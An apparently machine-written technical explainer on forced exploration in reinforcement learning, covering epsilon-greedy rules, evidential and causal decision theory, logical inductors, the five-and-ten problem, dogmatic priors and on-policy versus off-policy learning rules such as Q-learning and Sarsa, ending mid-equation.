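# Forced exploration in agents that predict their own behaviour

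## What are forced exploration and a self-referential policy?

Forced exploration is a technique from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act by trial and error. Such a program learns what an action does only by taking it, so if it takes only the actions it already rates highly, it may never discover that another was better. Designers therefore often add a rule that gives every available action some small positive probability, whatever the program's estimate of it. In most textbook problems this works and reduces reward only slightly. The rule's effect is harder to determine when the program's estimates depend on a prediction of its own behaviour, because the forced actions are part of that behaviour.

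### Agents, policies and values

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual setting. An agent interacts step by step with an environment it does not know. At each step it chooses an action and receives an observation together with a number, the reward. Its goal is a large total of rewards over time, and later rewards usually count for less. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards from now on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

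G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. It may be random, in which case π(a|s) stands for the probability that policy π picks action a in situation s. The value of an action is then

q_π(s, a) = the expected return if the agent takes a in s and follows π from then on.

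Note the last clause. An action has a value only relative to some policy for the steps that come after it.

The agent does not know these values, so it estimates them. The simplest estimate is the average of the returns that followed the action in the past. If the agent has never taken an action, the estimate is a default the designer chose. The greedy action is the one with the highest estimated value. An agent that always acts greedily can get stuck. If the default for an action is too low, or the first few tries were unlucky, the agent may keep avoiding that action and never correct the estimate.

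An agent may choose to try something unfamiliar because it has worked out that the information is worth more than what it would give up to get it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that this can happen with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment and plans ahead. An agent exploring for this reason would skip the experiment if it expected to lose too much by it, whereas forced exploration goes ahead whatever the agent estimates.

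### The epsilon-greedy rule

The most common form of forced exploration is the epsilon-greedy rule. The agent takes the greedy action with probability 1−ε and picks uniformly at random from all available actions with probability ε, which is called the exploration rate.

The random draw includes the greedy action, so with k actions the greedy one has probability 1−ε+ε/k and each of the others has ε/k. For two actions and ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The agent draws at random on one step in ten, but takes the non-greedy action on only one step in twenty. With ten actions and the same ε, the greedy action has probability 0.91 and each of the others has 0.01.

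If ε stays fixed and the process runs forever, the agent takes each action infinitely often. If the rewards for each action also come from a distribution that never changes, the averages converge to the true values, and the greedy action ends up being the best one. This guarantee applies only in the limit, and it assumes that an action brings the same rewards however the agent came to choose it. Leike notes that exploration also gives up rewards the agent could have had immediately, and may lead it into traps from which it cannot recover.

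Demski and Garrabrant suggest that a good way to implement forced exploration is to make an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. This rule works without a random number generator, but the agent must have beliefs about what it will do.

### How a policy comes to refer to itself

A policy is self-referential if the agent computes it from estimates that depend on a prediction of that policy's actions. The agent's self-model is the set of probabilities it assigns to its own present and future actions. Many problems don't require a self-model. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. The player has to think about the game but can treat himself as something fixed outside it. An agent that is part of the world it acts on can't do this, and self-reference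 can enter its reasoning in three ways.

One way a policy can be self-referential is through the agent's later actions. Take someone deciding whether to buy a year's gym membership for $300 when a single visit otherwise costs $10. The membership saves money only if she goes more than thirty times, so the sensible choice depends on a forecast of her own behaviour, which buying the membership may change. The definition of q_π has the same structure, since π governs every action after the first. When an agent uses its estimates to improve its policy, those estimates still describe the old policy, so the agent has to revise them. In standard problems with finitely many situations, alternating between evaluating the policy and improving it leads to an optimal policy. Forced exploration complicates this because the agent's actual future includes random steps. On-policy learning includes those steps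 in its estimates, whereas off-policy learning can leave them out.

Self-reference can also arise when an agent treats the action it is now choosing as a fact about the world and asks what else is likely given that fact. For example, a careful driver who has never run a red light might wonder how the evening would end if she ran this one. She would do it only with an injured passenger in the back seat, so given that she runs the light, she should expect to spend the night at a hospital. This is a sound inference about what sort of evening it is, but a poor guide to what running the light would cause. Software agents can make worse mistakes of this type. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that only has to pick the larger of two banknotes can end up taking the smaller.

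An agent's policy can also affect its payoffs through other people's predictions of it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer wants someone too honest to steal even when the theft would go unnoticed. If the interviewer is a very good judge of character, what the applicant would do alone on a night shift affects whether he gets the job. The interviewer responds to the applicant's policy before the applicant has acted on it. Problems in which payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's policy as well as on its action are called Newcomb-like.

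Real situations mix these. For example, an applicant who wonders whether a job is worth applying for is predicting his own later behaviour, and the interviewer is predicting it too.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

Decision theorists have two main ways of scoring an action, and these can give different scores when someone predicts what the agent will do. Both use utilities, which are numbers for how good an outcome is.

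Evidential expected utility weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the action. In the notation of *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), with actions A_i and outcomes O_j, the score of an action is

Σ_j P(O_j | A_i) · u(A_i, O_j).

This score is also called conditional expected utility. The conditional probability is usually defined as the ratio P(O and A) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it will not take A, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the score is undefined. This problem is near the centre of Demski and Garrabrant's survey.

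Causal expected utility starts from the states of affairs that the action cannot influence, K₁, K₂ and so on. The score is

Σ_i P(K_i) · u(A, K_i),

where u(A, K_i) is the utility of doing A when K_i holds. The probabilities here do not depend on the action, so learning that one is about to do A leaves the weights alone.

Newcomb's problem separates the two. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The predictor, which is highly accurate though perhaps not perfect, has already made its forecast, and the agent knows all of this.

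Suppose the forecast is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is measured in dollars. Evidential expected utility is p × $1,000,000 for taking one box and (1−p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking both. With p = 0.99 that is $990,000 against $11,000, and taking one box has the higher expected utility for any p above 0.5005. Causal expected utility treats the contents of the box as fixed. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected utility of q × $1,000,000, and taking both has exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. Philosophers have argued about which answer is right since Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. The 2026 paper holds that neither theory accurately captures the causal structure of the situation.

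The causal formula does not divide by P(A), so it avoids the difficulty with untaken actions, but only for an agent that already knows what each action does in each state. A learner has to find out u(A, K_i), and for many actions it can do so only by taking them.

One can keep the ratio in the evidential formula well defined by assuming that every action has a non-zero probability. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) requires this of the distribution that describes the environment, so the small parameter ε in its version of Newcomb's problem must be strictly positive. This requirement is weaker than forced exploration because it does not by itself make any agent take the unlikely action.

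### Logical inductors

An agent that reasons about its own output needs to assign probabilities to what that output will be. If the agent is a deterministic program, its output is a mathematical fact, like a distant digit of π. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a perfect Bayesian reasoner that knows its own source code should therefore already know what it will do. An actual program may not have had time to work out its output, so a probability between 0 and 1 would be more useful to it.

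*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced an algorithm that produces such numbers. It works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at these prices. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems, which settle some of the bets. Each day the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and looks for prices at which that combined trader would not trade.

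A logical inductor is, roughly, any sequence of prices against which no trading strategy can make unlimited profits if it runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited loss. For example, if there is no efficient way to work out far-off digits of π, the price of a $1 bet that such a digit is a 7 settles near 10 cents, because traders could keep profiting from any other price. The prices also become accurate about the inductor's own current prices, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is hopelessly inefficient and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. It also makes no decisions, so building an agent requires a program that consults the prices and then acts.

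Such a program has to estimate what would follow from each of its actions, and it can do this using conditional bets, which the market cancels if their condition fails. A reader's comment under Scott Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that traders can assemble these bets from ordinary shares. For example, suppose a share in "the agent presses the red button" costs 5 cents and a share in "the agent presses it and wins a prize" costs 2 cents. The implied probability of a prize, given a press, is then 0.4. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share in "presses and wins" for 2 cents and sell 0.4 of a share in "presses" for 2 cents, so the position costs nothing.

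| What happens | Trader's result |
|---|---|
| The agent presses and wins | receives $1, owes 40 cents: gains 60 cents |
| The agent presses and does not win | owes 40 cents: loses 40 cents |
| The agent does not press | both shares are worthless: no gain or loss |

The bottom row matters most for an agent that learns. As long as the agent never presses the red button, a trader can hold any opinion about it without losing money. The same comment adds that it isn't enough for the market to predict some presses, because the trader loses money on a wrong opinion only if the agent actually presses the button. Forced exploration ensures that the agent sometimes presses it.

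### Three senses of "coherent"

Someone who asks whether forced exploration is coherent for an agent of this kind may mean any of three things.

Someone who asks about a self-referential policy may be asking whether a consistent self-prediction exists. If the self-model gives an action probability p, let F(p) be the probability that the agent then takes it. The prediction is consistent if F(p) = p, but in some set-ups no such p exists. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drawing a map of an unfinished road for builders who will look at the map and build something else. This can happen to an epsilon-greedy agent. Suppose it has two actions and ε = 0.1, and one action looks better than the other when the agent gives it a probability below one half, and worse otherwise. Then F(p) is 0.95 when p is below one half and 0.05 otherwise, so it never equals p. Random exploration moves these values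 inward from 1 and 0 but doesn't remove the jump between them.

Exploration may also fail to supply the right information. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* observes that an exploring agent can take the same action either because it had the highest expected utility or because the exploration clause fired. The action may be more predictable in one case than in the other, and if the agent otherwise avoids the action, all the data about it come from the exploration clause. If a predictor is involved, the averages from those data can be accurate for random choices but wrong for deliberate ones.

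An agent might or might not endorse its own exploration rule, that is, keep it if it could rewrite its program. When the rule selects an action with a low estimated value, the agent's estimates give it a reason not to follow the rule. Garrabrant's post calls this the obvious problem with the method, since even a small chance of a bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. But an agent that has reason to distrust its estimates has some reason to keep a rule that tests them.

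The answers can differ within a single case. An epsilon-greedy agent might face two buttons, one of which destroys it. Its self-model can correctly assign a 5 per cent probability to pressing the fatal button, and it can correctly estimate what that button does, but it would delete the exploration rule if it could. The agent might instead face a long series of Newcomb-like problems in which no predictor can foresee its random steps. It may again predict its own behaviour correctly, and it may lose so little by exploring that it would keep the rule. But its random choices teach it only how much taking both boxes is worth when the predictor did not expect it to.

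## Why can a mistaken belief about an untried action survive?

While an agent avoids an action, it gets no results that could correct its opinion of that action. This can happen even if the agent makes no predictions about itself.

### A greedy agent with two arms

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among slot machines, called arms, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. Suppose arm A pays $1 with probability 0.9 and arm B with probability 0.1. The agent pulls each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average payout.

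With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, A fails on its first pull and B pays on its first. The averages are then 0 for A and 1 for B. B's average falls towards 0.1 as the agent keeps pulling B, but it stays above 0 because it includes one success. The agent therefore never pulls A again, and A's average stays at 0. The agent goes on earning about 10 cents a pull instead of the 90 cents it could average with A.

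*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives a lower bound of 0.01 on the chance that a greedy agent misses the best arm, and a 0.9² = 0.81 chance that it loses nothing after its first pulls. In the remaining cases, the arms start out tied. If both fail at first, they stay tied until one succeeds, and the agent then keeps to that arm for good. If the agent breaks ties by a coin flip, including these cases brings the total chance of getting stuck on B to about 0.019. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) likewise proves that, with any number of arms, once some arm's first pull has succeeded, a greedy agent never returns to an arm whose first pull failed.

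A stuck agent misses out on about $800 over 1,000 pulls, but the average loss from getting stuck is only about $15 per run. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε fixed at 0.1 would pull the worse arm on one step in twenty and lose about $40. Over a short run, greedy choice can therefore lose less on average, even though a few agents using it never recover.

Pulling each arm more often at the start does not guarantee that a greedy agent will keep trying both. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a greedy agent first tries each of two arms a fixed number of times. The reader must prove that the probability of its never trying the second arm again is at least some constant times the gap between the arms' mean rewards. The suggested proof uses the case where the second arm's average comes out too low in the trial pulls and the first arm's average then stays above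 that level for the rest of the run.

A mistaken belief about other arms can also survive when the agent is right about the arm it keeps pulling. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) studies agents that know the arms' rewards must fit one of several patterns. A false pattern may match the true one on a single arm, the decoy, but wrongly make it the best arm. If early samples from the other arms happen to fit the false pattern, the agent settles on the decoy. Its average for the decoy can then stay close to the correct value, which both patterns predict, so further pulls give it no reason to doubt the false pattern.

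### The five-and-ten problem as a betting market

The bandit agent needed bad luck to go wrong. An agent that scores its actions by conditional expected utility doesn't, as Scott Garrabrant showed with the five-and-ten problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. In each round n the agent takes either $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount divided by ten, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. A logical inductor supplies the estimates E_n, and the agent follows this rule:

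A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

One would like the agent to learn to take the ten. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which it settles on the five instead.

In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It spends the money on conditional bets that keep the estimate for the five near 0.5 and the estimate for the ten near 0, so the agent takes the five. The trader loses nothing on its bets about the five, because they were accurate. The market cancels the bets about the ten, because the agent did not take the ten. The trader still has all its money and does the same in the next round.

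Suppose a share in "the agent takes the ten" costs 2 cents, and the rich trader holds the price of a share in "the agent takes the ten and gets utility 1" down to 0.02 cents. The implied value of the ten is 0.01. To keep the price there, the trader sells the second share to anyone who wants it and, for each share sold, buys a hundredth of the first share, which also costs 0.02 cents. If the agent took the ten, the trader would owe $1 and collect 1 cent, losing 99 cents. But the agent takes the five, so both shares are worthless and the trader loses nothing. Traders with the correct opinion never collect their winnings, so they never become rich enough to move the price.

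Throughout, the market correctly predicts that the agent will take the five. It still qualifies as a logical inductor, since no trader can make unlimited profits from a bet that is always called off. Garrabrant assumes that each round's result is known before the next begins, but if results come in more slowly, the trader can use only rounds that are far enough apart.

Under forced exploration, Garrabrant's revised agent takes the ten whenever the market's probability that it will do so falls below ε, and follows the same rule for the five. The trader then loses money because its bets about the ten sometimes count. The agent converges to taking the ten in all but a proportion ε of rounds.

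The example shows that the definition of a logical inductor allows the mistake, but not that a typical inductor would make it. Sam Eisenstat, answering a question under the post, explained that these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often study worst cases instead, such as a rich, hostile trader. He thought such cases could be expected to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question.

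### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

An agent can make the same mistake by deduction alone, without a market. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world returns 5 if the agent outputs 5, and 10 if it outputs 10. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent outputs 5 it gets x, and if it outputs 10 it gets y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

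If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though it seems that no such proof could exist. The argument for this uses the statement P, "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and, since 5 is more than 0, takes the five.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
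4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's own proof system can establish this.
5. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a proof of P would imply P, then it can prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Strictly speaking, P is true, so the agent won't find an error in it by thinking for longer. But P is useless for choosing an action, because "if the agent takes the ten it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason.

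They admit that this agent is lopsided, since a proof can only lead it to take the five. A more even-handed agent could accept any proof about what the two actions bring, trying short proofs first. It would take the ten here, because the direct proof is very short. But someone could rewrite the world program to do the same thing in a way that is harder to follow, which would make the direct proof longer while hardly lengthening the spurious one.

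A common remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent takes an action if it proves that it will not take that action. In the five-and-ten problem, the world program makes it easy to prove that taking the ten brings 10. If the agent could also prove that taking the ten brings 0, the two results would together prove that it doesn't take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten, so the proof system would have proved something false. Therefore, if the system proves only truths and the agent searches long enough to combine the two results, there is no proof that taking the ten brings 0.

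*Musings on Exploration* treats the chicken rule as an implicit form of exploration, comparable to the explicit step in Garrabrant's market agent. A comment there adds that the rule never has to fire, although the agent can't know this. The agent therefore avoids the harm of bad actions but also gets no data from them, so it has to work out what an action does by reasoning alone.

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it pointed out that agents don't need a separate chicken rule in settings that use modal logic or a halting oracle, an idealised device that can tell whether any program ever stops. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) describes an agent that collects every provable statement of the form "if this action, then this outcome" and picks the action with the best outcome on the list. If this agent could prove that it would not take some action,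 it could also prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome, since anything follows from a false condition. It would then take the action, as the chicken rule would require.

This led cousin_it to conclude that the market agent's problem seems to come from approximating an ideal reasoner, not from the ideal itself. Eisenstat agreed that proofs could handle the example. An inductor that respects ordinary logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved would get the five-and-ten problem right. He saw the example as illustrating harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions would lead to and has to generalise from past cases.

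### Why a small probability is not enough

A tiny probability of taking an action is enough to make its conditional expected utility well defined, but the estimate can still be very poor. The conditional estimate is a quotient:

E(U | A) = E(U × 1_A) / P(A),

where 1_A is 1 if the agent takes action A and 0 if it doesn't. The numerator is a joint estimate, which covers both whether the agent takes the action and how well it turns out. If the joint estimate is wrong by an amount e, the quotient is wrong by e / P(A).

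Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the action is really worth 0.8, and the joint estimate is too low by 0.001.

| Probability of the action | Correct joint value | Joint estimate | Implied value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.399 | 0.798 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | −0.0002 | −0.2 |

The same small error barely matters in the top row but produces an impossible answer in the bottom one. *Musings on Exploration* makes this point about conditional estimates in general, citing a theorem from *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), which developed a theory of the best estimates a reasoner with limited computing power can make. An agent whose exploration rate decays over time divides by a smaller and smaller number.

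The betting market has the same weakness. The rich trader in the example loses 99 cents per share if the agent takes the ten. If the agent does so with probability 0.001, a trader selling one share per round loses about a tenth of a cent per round on average. At that rate, $1,000 would last about a million rounds.

A precise estimate can also be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose going right is worth 10 to a healthy agent and −100 to a damaged one. If only damage ever sends the agent right, its expected utility given that it goes right is −100. This is accurate, but it is a bad reason for a healthy agent to keep left. Now suppose the agent also forces itself to go right once in a hundred occasions, while cosmic rays send it right once in a million. The agent is then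 healthy nearly every time it goes right, and the estimate rises to about 9.99.

Uncertainty alone does not have this effect. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is only 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof within that 95 per cent.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

The same difficulty arises in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds optimally to the other players' strategies and correctly predicts what they would do, even in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) relaxes the second condition. Players must still respond optimally to their beliefs, but those beliefs need to be correct only about situations that actually occur. Players can therefore hold a mistaken belief about a situation that never arises and repeat the equilibrium forever without seeing anything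 that contradicts it. The paper itself compares this to bandit problems.

*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) contains a game in which a mistaken belief about an untried action can survive. When two players remain, the first can drop out, which gives him 1 and the other player 0, or pass. If he passes, the second player can drop out, which gives her 1 and him 0, or pass, which gives them 2 each. She would pass. But if he expects her to drop out, he drops out first, and the game ends before he can find out that he was wrong.

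The paper examines how far mistaken beliefs can survive when players are patient and willing to experiment. In one example, a society teaches its children that lightning strikes criminals. Patient young people would commit a few crimes to test this, and would learn that lightning strikes the innocent just as often. The Code of Hammurabi relied on the belief that a river drowned the guilty and spared the innocent. To test this, an accuser would have to make a false accusation. But accusers can act only after a crime, and crimes are rare if people obey the law. Even a patient accuser has little reason to experiment, because it would be a long time before they could use what they learned.

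Forcing every action to occur would eventually test both beliefs, but at very different rates. If each person departs from custom on 1 per cent of occasions, the lightning belief is tested on one occasion in a hundred. Testing the river belief requires a crime followed by a false accusation, which happens on only one occasion in ten thousand.

A government can also hold mistaken beliefs about policies it has not tried. The economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns observed under one economic policy may not hold under another, a point known as the Lucas critique. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, traced this problem to such beliefs.

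### Dogmatic priors

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a set of weights for the possible environments, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. Even if it gives every possibility some weight, it may never find out the truth. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed this for AIXI, which gives every computable environment a positive weight.

The construction starts from any computable policy π and an ordinary prior. It adds a new environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, the new environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which is called "going to hell". The new environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior gets δ/2, where δ is a small positive number, so the new environment's share of the total weight is 1/(1+δ).

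While the agent follows π, both parts of this combined prior make the same predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.01. The hell environment then has a weight of about 0.9901 and the ordinary prior about 0.0099. Departing from π is worth 0 in the hell environment and at most 1 under the ordinary prior, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. AIXI will therefore follow π as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.01. It would keep a policy worth 0.02 even if the alternative would in fact give the maximum reward forever.

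The result doesn't depend on a single strange environment. In his thesis, Leike adapted the proof by giving each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. Each twin gets much more weight than the original.

*Musings on Exploration* compares this to the five-and-ten problem, where a rich trader keeps its money because the market cancels its bets. The hell environment similarly keeps its weight because the agent never tests it. The post also gives reasons to doubt that such false fears would be common in practice. An extra law that applies only to one action makes an environment more complicated, so a prior that favours simplicity gives that environment less weight. The danger would also have to be impossible to detect except by taking the action, and real dangers usually leave clues elsewhere. For example, people can learn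 what a full nuclear arsenal would do from small tests and from physics.

A commenter on the post disputes the claim about clues, arguing that a prior may also contain simple hypotheses that predict well up to some critical moment and then mislead the agent. No earlier evidence would help the agent then.

For AIXI itself, Leike and Hutter write that an added exploration component can alleviate the problem, as can optimism about the unknown.

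### Knowing the value of one's own policy

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, calls the ability to learn the value of one's own actions on-policy value convergence, which means that the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows approaches the true value over time. The agent's data all come from following that policy, so it can't distinguish between two environments that differ only in what would happen if it acted differently.

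Suppose an agent's current policy is worth 0.5. The agent gives 99 per cent probability to a world where any departure from the policy brings 0 forever, and 1 per cent to a world where a departure brings 1 forever. It estimates that departing is worth 0.01, so it stays. It expects 0.5 and gets 0.5, so its on-policy estimate is perfect. If the second world is the real one, the agent loses half of the achievable value forever, and nothing it observes will reveal this.

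Leike proposes a measure of how much an agent still has to learn, called exploration potential. Each world that the agent considers possible has a best policy, and the gap for that world is the difference between the policy's true value there and the agent's estimate of its value. Exploration potential is the average of these gaps, weighted by the worlds' probabilities. In the first world the best policy is to stay, and the gap is 0. In the second the best policy is to depart, and the gap is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The exploration potential is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. It stays at this value forever because the agent never sees anything that changes the two probabilities.

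An exploration potential as small as 0.0099 can still allow a large loss, because Leike's bound on a greedy agent's loss divides it by the probability the agent gives to the true world. If the second world is the true one, the bound is 0.0099 / 0.01 = 0.99, well above the actual loss of 0.5. Leike also proves that, if each environment has a sufficiently clear-cut best policy, an agent can come to act optimally in all of them only if its exploration potential falls to zero.

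Forced exploration gives the agent data about single departures from its policy, but another policy may differ from the agent's at every step. If a reward comes only after ten particular actions in a row, and the agent takes each with probability 0.05, it will complete the sequence about once in ten trillion attempts. Leike gives the practical example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an epsilon-greedy agent takes far too long to find its first reward.

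## How does exploration noise change an agent's value estimates?

Forced exploration supplies data, but it also affects which actions the agent takes later. An action that is worth taking if the agent will always act greedily afterwards may not be worth taking if it will keep choosing some actions at random. The designer of a learning rule therefore has to decide whether its value estimates should account for the agent's own exploration.

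### Three update rules

Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa are three widely used learning rules that differ on exactly this point. Each keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. When the agent takes a in s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′, the rule moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [target − Q(s, a)].

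The step size η lies between 0 and 1. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, and each rule calculates that value differently.

| Rule | Target | Future policy it values |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) | always greedy from the next step on |
| Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next | the agent's real policy, exploration included |
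| Expected Sarsa | r + γ Σ_b π(b\|s′) Q(s′, b) | the agent's real policy, exploration included |

Suppose the new situation offers two actions with estimates of 1 and 0, there is no immediate reward or discounting, and ε = 0.1. Q-learning's target is 1. Sarsa's target depends on which action the agent takes, so it is 1 in 95 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. Expected Sarsa's target is always 0.95. If the old estimate was 0.8 and η is 0.5, Q-learning raises it to 0.9 and Expected Sarsa to 0.875, while Sarsa either raises it to 0.9 or cuts it to 0.4.

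Sarsa and Expected Sarsa, used in this way, therefore estimate the on-policy value, while Q-learning estimates an off-policy value. Q-learning still needs exploration to gather data, but exploration affects only which table entries it updates and how often.

Expected Sarsa is also the only one of the three that uses the agent's probabilities for its own next action, so it is a small example of learning with a self-model. If those probabilities describe a greedy agent instead of the real one, Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning.

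### The ledge and the safe path

Suppose an agent must choose between a ledge of n steps that leads to a reward of 1 and a safe path that leads to a reward of 0.5. At each step on the ledge, the agent can go forward or step off, and stepping off ends the run with no reward. There is no discounting, and ε is 0.1.

The greedy action on the ledge is to go forward. With two actions, an epsilon-greedy agent steps off with probability ε/2 = 0.05 each time, so it reaches the end of an n-step ledge with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is the ledge's on-policy value, which is 0.513 for 13 steps and 0.488 for 14. A Sarsa agent that has learned the correct values therefore takes a ledge of up to 13 steps and takes the safe path if the ledge is longer.

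Q-learning's estimate for taking the ledge is 1, however long the ledge is. At the last step, going forward earns 1 and stepping off earns 0. Q-learning uses the larger of the two, so its estimate for going forward one step earlier also rises to 1, and so on back to the fork. A fall lowers only the estimate for stepping off.

| Ledge | Agent | Estimate for the ledge | Greedy choice at the fork | Average reward on that path | Reward with exploration off |
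|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | Q-learning | 1 | ledge | 0.599 | 1 |
| 10 steps | Sarsa | 0.599 | ledge | 0.599 | 1 |
| 20 steps | Q-learning | 1 | ledge | 0.358 | 1 |
| 20 steps | Sarsa | 0.358 | safe path | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the short ledge, both agents act the same way and differ only in their forecasts. Sarsa's forecast is correct while the agent explores and too low once exploration stops. On the long ledge, the Q-learning agent does worse than the Sarsa agent by about 0.14 a run during exploration and better by 0.5 a run afterwards. If we ignore the random choices at the fork, Q-learning does better overall when there are more than about 28 runs without exploration for every 100 with it.

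The Q-learning agent on the long ledge estimates that it will get 1 but gets 0.358 on average, and no amount of experience changes this. It has plenty of data, unlike an agent that is wrong about an action it hasn't tried, but its update rule never compares the estimate at the fork with the total it then receives. The estimate would be correct if the agent stopped exploring at the fork, but it keeps exploring.

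The longest ledge that Sarsa takes depends on the exploration rate, ε. It is 6 steps when ε is 0.2, 13 when ε is 0.1, and 138 when ε is 0.01, so halving the rate roughly doubles the maximum length.

Importance sampling can also estimate the noiseless value from complete runs, by giving more weight to runs that a greedy agent would have been more likely to produce. A greedy agent always crosses the ledge and an exploring agent crosses it with probability 0.95ⁿ, so each successful crossing gets a weight of 1/0.95ⁿ and each fall gets a weight of 0. With 14 steps, about half of the runs count, each with a weight slightly above 2. With 100 steps, only about six runs in a thousand count, each with a weight of about 169. The weighted average is still correct in expectation, but it depends on very few runs.

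### Cliff walking

A textbook experiment called cliff walking compares Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid. The agent starts in one bottom corner and has to reach the other, and the cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent can move in four directions, ε is 0.1, and there is no discounting.

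After an initial period, Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge. Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Over the 500 episodes in the textbook's graph, Q-learning earned less reward per episode than Sarsa because its random moves sometimes took it over the edge.

With four directions, exploration sends the agent over the cliff with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025 on each step beside it. If ten cells of the path border the cliff, the agent has about a 22 per cent chance of falling at least once, and loses more than 22 points on average as a result. Walking one row higher adds two steps, so the detour is better. With no exploration, the detour has no benefit and the path along the edge is best.

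A later experiment on the same cliff-walking task added Expected Sarsa. Over the first 100 episodes, averaged over 50,000 runs, it did better than the other two rules at every step size. In runs of 100,000 episodes, ordinary Sarsa came close to it only with a small step size, and with large ones Sarsa's estimates diverged. Moves in cliff walking are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the agent's own choices. Sarsa has to average over many of these random choices to estimate their effect. Expected Sarsa evidently does better because it can calculate that effect from the probabilities in the exploration rule.

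### When exploration stays and when it fades

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved what Sarsa learns in the long run. Their opening example has three situations, two actions (left and right) and a discount factor of 0.9. In one situation, if the agent never explores, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If it explores on half its steps, going right is worth 58.6 and going left 58.8, because going right leads to a place where a random action can greatly reduce the reward. The best action therefore depends on the exploration rate, even in this small, deterministic problem.

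If the exploration rate stays fixed, the values that Sarsa is looking for must satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) [(1−ε) max_b Q(s′, b) + ε × (average of Q(s′, b) over all b)],

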